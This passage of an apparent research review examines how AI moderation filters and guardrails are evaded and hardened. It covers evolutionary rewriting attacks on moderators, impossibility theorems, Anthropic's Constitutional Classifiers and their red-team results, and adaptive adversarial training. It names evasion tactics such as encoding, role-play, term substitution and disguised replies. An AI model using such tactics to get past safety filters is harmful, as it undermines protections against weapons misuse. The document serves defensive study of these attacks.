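The seven large models missed 38.4% of the original texts on average. This rate is high partly because every text had already got past a platform's moderation. After twelve rounds, the attacker's average success rate was 80.3%. The static test ranked these models in roughly the right order but greatly underestimated how often an attacker would succeed. GPT-5.5's lead of more than five points over Gemini also disappeared.

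Results here also vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of the rewritten abuse but 97.7% of the rewritten texts about gambling and fraud. Fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data helped one small model by three points and did not help the other two.

Jian and colleagues checked their measure against human judgement on 438 texts that moderators had passed. People agreed that the harmful meaning survived in 228 (84%) of the 272 texts that the measure counted as successes, and also found it in 128 (77%) of the 166 that the measure rejected. The researchers therefore call their success rates a conservative lower bound, which is probably too strong. Those rates average about 85% across all thirteen moderators. If people confirmed 84% of those successes and found harm in 77% of all the remaining texts, the total would be about 83% at most. The published rates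 seem roughly right, but there is no good reason to think they are too low.

The choice of attacker affected the results more than the choice of moderator. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran the attack in the main test. The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models as attackers.

| Model that ran the attack | Readable success against Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0 |
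| Qwen3-32B | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29 |

Gemini was the filter each time, so the success rates reflect the attacker as well as the filter. GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced something harmless for 79.49% of the texts. About 60% of the texts it did rewrite succeeded. Its overall success rate of 12.29% is well below the 37.1% that an attacker would have achieved by submitting the original texts unchanged. A developer who reported only the 12.29% would make Gemini look very robust. Each attacking model also scored whether its own rewrites kept the original meaning, so the three rates were not measured in quite the same way.

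An attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. This also applies to tests with people, such as the human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers. A high rate shows that some attacker can succeed, but the rate may be low only because the attacker was weak.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 final rewrites made for each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, whether or not they had succeeded, and submitted them unchanged to the other two models. Between 72.3% and 76.6% had succeeded against the model they were made for, and between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded against the others. The second range is about 14 to 21 points above the share of original texts that those models had missed. Practising on a different filter therefore helps an attacker, but much less than attacking the real one.

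EvoHarmBench includes no harmless texts, so it cannot show whether the more robust moderators just block more text overall. The instructions for at least one category also told the moderators to avoid excessive blocking, and stricter instructions might have stopped more of the rewrites. The results show that learned filters are vulnerable to search, but the researchers did not test a keyword list, so we cannot tell whether learned filters are less vulnerable than lists.

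### Does every set of guardrails have a gap?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) tries to prove that all filters have errors, whereas tests can only show errors in particular filters. He is a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* has published the proof, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

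His main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length and that a policy forbids infinitely many of them. He models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only after verifying a proof of it. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, so the statement must be true of some of them.

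Now suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Most of this program stays the same whatever $n$ is, and writing $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify any of these statements, even though some of them are true.

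Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but the proof doesn't seem to establish this. It shows that the checker cannot verify a truth about the length of the programs that output a prompt $x$, but a filter can block $x$ without knowing that length. By the paper's definition, $x$ is one of the prompts that the policy blocks. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks everything, which no prompt can evade. Vassilev argues more convincingly, though informally, that a finite set of rules has to deal with an unlimited number of ways to express a harmful purpose.

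Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't distinguish a keyword list from a classifier, because it covers every filter that runs on a computer. It also doesn't establish how common the evading prompts are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding them. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating frequently and recovering quickly, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as Help Net Security quotes him.

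### Policies that a program can enforce exactly

Amer and colleagues distinguish banned phrases from harmful meaning. They consider a language model that can produce every finite text, and conclude that a filter can block all the forbidden outputs and pass all the permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it.

A policy is undecidable if no algorithm can classify every text correctly under it, so no filter for such a policy can be perfect. If a filter were wrong about only a finite number of texts, a list of exceptions could correct those errors and make it perfect. Every filter for an undecidable policy is therefore wrong about infinitely many texts.

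A keyword filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases, since it only has to search for them. But no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on every program that would perform a harmful action when run, because whether a program would do so is undecidable.

This difference is between the two policies, not the two tools. A keyword list used to enforce the policy on harmful programs would also be wrong infinitely often. Keyword lists block the question about killing a Python process precisely because they match phrases perfectly.

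*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents that run programs. A finite blacklist of programs cannot block every dangerous one, because there are infinitely many. An algorithm can block them all, but only if it also blocks some safe programs. Keyword lists differ from such a blacklist because a single keyword matches infinitely many texts, and a list of every letter of the alphabet would block practically everything. The result therefore doesn't show that keyword lists are worse than classifiers.

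It is also unclear whether the undecidability results apply to ordinary harmful requests. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that carries out every encoded instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make errors very rarely. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9999% of the probability. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs on average. If the policy is undecidable, this filter is still wrong about infinitely many texts. Such filters exist for undecidable policies, but no general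 method can construct them.

If prompts and outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of each, so a perfect filter always exists for either, in principle as a table with a verdict for each text. This conflicts with Vassilev's claim that his result extends to real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could build the table. An existence proof doesn't establish how much effort a defender would need to build a perfect filter, or an attacker to find an evading prompt.

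### Filters that are faster than the model they protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) takes limits on computation into account. It studies a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. The filter's developers can query the model during training, but once deployed, the filter cannot access the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also pass innocent prompts with high probability, and there must be a great many different ones.

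The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers generally believe they exist but have not proved it.

Under these assumptions, for any suitable source of innocent prompts, there is some language model and some source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the filter flagged adversarial prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, its verdicts would tell them apart. In the terms used for classifiers, therefore,

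$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of innocent prompts would catch only about 1% of the adversarial ones, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

This is a much stronger conclusion than the existence of a single evading prompt. The adversarial prompts also take about as long to generate as the innocent ones, so the attack needs little extra computing time. But the theorem establishes only that some language models have this weakness, and the researchers constructed one that does. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that apparently artificial weaknesses have turned into real ones before, as in a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost more than $60 million. The result is a good reason not to claim that fast filters are secure in principle,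 but it isn't evidence about how often attacks succeed against the models that companies deploy.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model. The result depends on the harm being hard to recognise from the text. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

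The theorem about prompts applies to both keyword lists and small guard models, since both are much faster than a large language model and neither uses its internals. It doesn't cover a guard model as slow as the model it protects, or an activation probe, which reads the results of the protected model's own computation. It also doesn't show that either would work. The barrier it describes depends on how much computation a filter can draw on, not on whether the filter was trained.

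## How much does training on generated attacks help?

Developers can look for attacks that get past a classifier before attackers find them, and add those attacks to its training data. Language models make this much less work, because they can write the attacks. It is harder to establish whether a classifier trained this way will also catch attacks its developers didn't think of.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

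*Constitutional Classifiers* describes two filters that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

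A language model with no training to refuse then wrote requests for the categories on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by using software to translate these, paraphrase them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. They also had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques. Poor attacks can make a classifier worse, so the researchers recommend checking that each one gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

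The training data also included rewritten harmless examples and ordinary harmless text. If the researchers had rewritten only the harmful examples, the classifiers could have learned to flag odd formats instead of harm.

The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads only Claude's reply. Users receive a reply a little at a time, so the output classifier computes a score after every token and stops the reply once a score passes the threshold. Each training label applies to a whole reply, however, so the classifier has to learn to predict from the opening tokens whether the complete reply will be harmful. Let $\sigma(z_t)$ be its estimated probability of harm after token $t$. Training compares the label with

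$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $\omega$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. At first only the current estimate counts, and later only the highest one so far. Suppose the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. The low third estimate comes too late to help, because the system has already stopped the reply at the second token. With $\omega = 1$, the value for the third token is therefore still 0.95, and if the reply is harmless, training treats that as an error.

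### What checking the answer adds

An attacker can word a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the information the attacker wants. A question about making a poison might be framed as fiction or homework, but the answer would still have to name materials and steps. The output classifier never receives the request, so the request's wording can affect its decision only by changing the reply. This makes the classifier much less dependent on wording, but an attacker can still ask the model to disguise its answer. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block requests for coded or disguised replies.

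The researchers measured each filter's contribution by running a random tenth of the prompts that red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had submitted to an early version. These prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier may help more than these figures show, because the red teamers had been attacking a system with both filters. People who only had to get past the input classifier would probably have written different prompts.

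### The prototype and its human attackers

In Anthropic's main test with people, the researchers chose 405 participants from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Each participant tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which may be too high because they calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours.

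Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best single report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product Anthropic could sell. The result therefore doesn't show how well a filter with an acceptable false positive rate would have worked. But indiscriminate blocking can't fully explain the result, because a filter that blocked 44% of prompts at random would have let most attacks through on the first or second attempt.

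The most successful reports mainly used innocuous rewording or very long answers that earned points from the automated grader for their length. The researchers believe the grader overrated many of these answers. They may be right, but innocuous rewording is also the standard way to get past a keyword list, so the prototype still had some of the same weakness.

They required answers to all the questions because a weapon takes many steps to make, and a person without expertise needs help with most of them. In a simplified model, someone with an unprotected language model completes each step with a probability of 95%. Against the prototype, the researchers assume that the person gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one, with a 50% chance of completing the step, the other 40%. The chance per step is then

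$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps of a process falls from 7.7% to about two in a million. This calculation assumes that nobody can retry a failed step, so it exaggerates the protection, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It still shows why a filter that sometimes fails can be worth having.

### Synthetic attacks on a usable version

The figures Anthropic quotes most often come from a different system and a different kind of test. The researchers trained new classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, using a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. In a static test with synthetic jailbreaks, Claude refused 14% without the classifiers and over 95% with them.

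The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this was about 19 extra refusals, an increase that was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, where a classifier of this kind is most likely to make mistakes.

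The test attacks, which the researchers call "held-out", varied in how closely they resembled the training data. A subset of 5,681 used techniques and rewritings that were absent from the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's post, 4.4% of the 10,000 prompts in the full test succeeded, so that rate seems to include attacks that resembled the training examples. Even if all of the roughly 440 successes came from the unfamiliar subset, about 92% of that subset would still have failed, which is a good result for new wording and formats.

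The attacks all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject that the constitution describes, so the result isn't evidence about new kinds of harm. The researchers also appear to have chosen the classifiers' thresholds partly by performance on the same set of jailbreaks, which would make the result somewhat too favourable.

Other results suggest more directly that varied training examples help. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when the researchers trained them on more data and used more kinds of rewriting. Larger classifiers caught more too, and for input classifiers the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks shrank as the model grew. The trained classifiers also beat three prompted judges, even though the judges used a larger Claude model and one received 32 examples from the training data.

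### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to its post, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. All 339 got past the first of eight questions, so the count may leave out people who never got past it.

For five days nobody answered all eight questions, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. (Its later post, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that the universal jailbreak came from a bug bounty programme, which is easy to confuse with the earlier test of the prototype.)

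The successful strategies included encoding text, role-playing and replacing harmful terms with harmless ones. People also use the last method against keyword lists, but here it took considerable effort to make it work on all eight questions.

The contest favoured attackers in some respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated the most persistent users and retrained the classifiers. But the contest lasted only a week, and real attackers have no such deadline.

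### What changed in the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains how Anthropic redesigned the system after further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attacks hid a request by spreading it through harmless material, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense when read without the request. These attacks often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. The loss varied so much between attacks that the researchers expected someone to find attacks that reduced it.

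An exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request, replaced the separate classifiers. The next version used less compute by having a small classifier check every conversation and send only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger classifier. In the final version, an activation probe does the initial check, and when it flags a conversation, the system combines its score with the larger classifier's.

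Training a probe to score a reply token by token raises a problem. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards one half. The researchers therefore weight each token's error by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ (here 1) sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. If two positions have averages of −3 and 2, the second gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty, but a confident false alarm costs it a lot.

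For each version, red teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
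| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The final system's low rate is based on a single vulnerability, found in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement. The comparison still isn't exact, because the guarded models and some of the questions and payments changed between tests.

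No one in these tests found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made that version look safer than it was.

The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but they measured the older design at 0.073%. The reduction in computation is much larger. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, mainly because a probe adds almost none and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more computationally intensive stage.

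These probes did far better than the ones Wang and colleagues trained on two small collections. The best probe used all the model's layers and was trained on Anthropic's large set of synthetic examples. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, it missed fewer than 2% of attacks in about 7,000 conversations from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. The difference is further evidence that Wang's probes failed mainly because their training data was narrow. However, Anthropic's probe only has to recognise one broad subject, and it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

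### What outside testers found

Anthropic ran or organised all of these tests itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in February 2026 that it had found universal jailbreaks against both the deployed Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran in July. It reports no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for far less.

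The results are compatible because the models, attacks and budgets were different. They don't prove that the classifiers improved between February and July. FAR.AI tested each model's safeguards as a whole, including refusal training, so its ranking can't show how much of the difference came from classifiers. But the cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold between models, which is unlikely to be just noise.

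UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an earlier review of models released between 2022 and October 2025, supports the same conclusion. Computer Weekly reports that the institute could bypass every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### DARWIN and the value of a changing attacker

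In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a classifier gains when the training attacks change in response to its errors, which Anthropic's papers don't isolate. They trained a public guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. In every round, an automated attacker with a growing collection of strategies looked for disguised prompts that the current guard model would misclassify, and the guard model then trained on them.

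The attacker disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. A separate model removed any prompt whose purpose had changed, and the rest kept their original labels. For a prompt $x$ with label $y$ and disguised version $\tilde{x}$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(G(\tilde{x}),y)+\mathrm{CE}(G(x),y)$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the guard model $G$ gives the correct label a high probability. The second term helps it to keep handling ordinary prompts correctly.

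The researchers trained other copies on the same number of examples to find out what the changing attacker contributed. The table gives average recall on nine sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before further training | 84.7 |
| Fixed set of generated attacks | 89.6 |
| Attacks on the current guard model, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3 |
| Attacks on the current guard model, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5 |
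| Strategies grow, but without feedback from the guard model | 91.7 |
| Full method | 95.0 |

About half of the ten-point gain came from training on generated attacks at all, and the other half from letting the attacker adapt. One benchmark, S-Eval, accounts for about two fifths of the gain, since recall on it rose from 52% to 90%. Without S-Eval, the average would have risen from 88.8% to 95.6%. The attacker's strategies came partly from public sources, so some of the jailbreaks in these public benchmarks may not have been new to the guard model.

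Qi and colleagues therefore also excluded whole families of attack from training and from the attacker's development. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests and tested successive versions of the guard model on the same prompts. The share that got through fell from 54% for an early version to 26% for the final one. It fell only to 38% when the attacker used in training got no feedback from the guard model, and to 49% when that attacker used a fixed collection of 50 strategies. Training against an adaptive attacker generalised to unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of them still succeeded, even though the prompts weren't adapted to the final version.

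The final guard model passed 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. It passed only 80% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, but that was still the best result in the comparison, and YuFeng-XGuard passed just 59%. The final model passed nearly all the prompts in six other harmless sets, but these are an easy test because they consist of ordinary material such as school science and arithmetic. It had better recall than the original Qwen3Guard on all nine harmful sets and passed at least as many harmless prompts on all eight harmless sets, so a stricter threshold can't explain the improvement.

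When the researchers left the harmless training prompts undisguised, the pass rate on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts fell from 80% to 59%, and when they removed the harmless training prompts altogether, it fell to 25%. Recall on harmful prompts rose in both cases, so a developer who measured only recall would have preferred the worse models. The guard model had apparently learned to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm. Similarly, Tasawong and colleagues found that guard models react to words typical of harmful prompts.

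### Retraining compared with adding a word

Adding a missed word to a keyword list works immediately but doesn't catch synonyms. Retraining a classifier on a missed attack takes longer and is less certain to work, but it can help with attacks the developers have never seen, as it did in DARWIN.

Training on generated attacks helps more with some attacks and systems than with others. In Ming and colleagues' study, automated retraining worked for nearly all the new threats. Anthropic's researchers had less success fine-tuning the language models themselves on successful attacks, because the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. This was one of their reasons for building separate classifiers.

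Unlike adding words to a list, retraining can also undo earlier progress, because it can change how a classifier labels any text. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends regression tests, which check whether a new version has become worse at handling a particular type of jailbreak. In DARWIN, later versions of the guard model generally remained resistant to earlier attacks, probably in part because each round continued from the previous version and included undisguised prompts.

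More training examples won't help an output classifier recognise an answer that makes sense only alongside the request if the classifier never receives the request. Anthropic therefore replaced its output classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. The researchers used their standard input classifier for this, without training it specially for the new role. It was also larger than the output classifier, so the extra context may not explain all of the improvement.

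Government testers have contributed to repairs of this kind. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the American and British institutes each examined several versions of the classifiers before deployment. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, this led to changes to the architecture and targeted improvements to the filters.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at UK AISI finds attacks, reports them to companies and helps to fix them. He notes that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Developers therefore need to search for new errors after each repair. If they only replay the attack that prompted the repair, they learn little more than someone who adds a word to a keyword list and checks that the filter now catches it.
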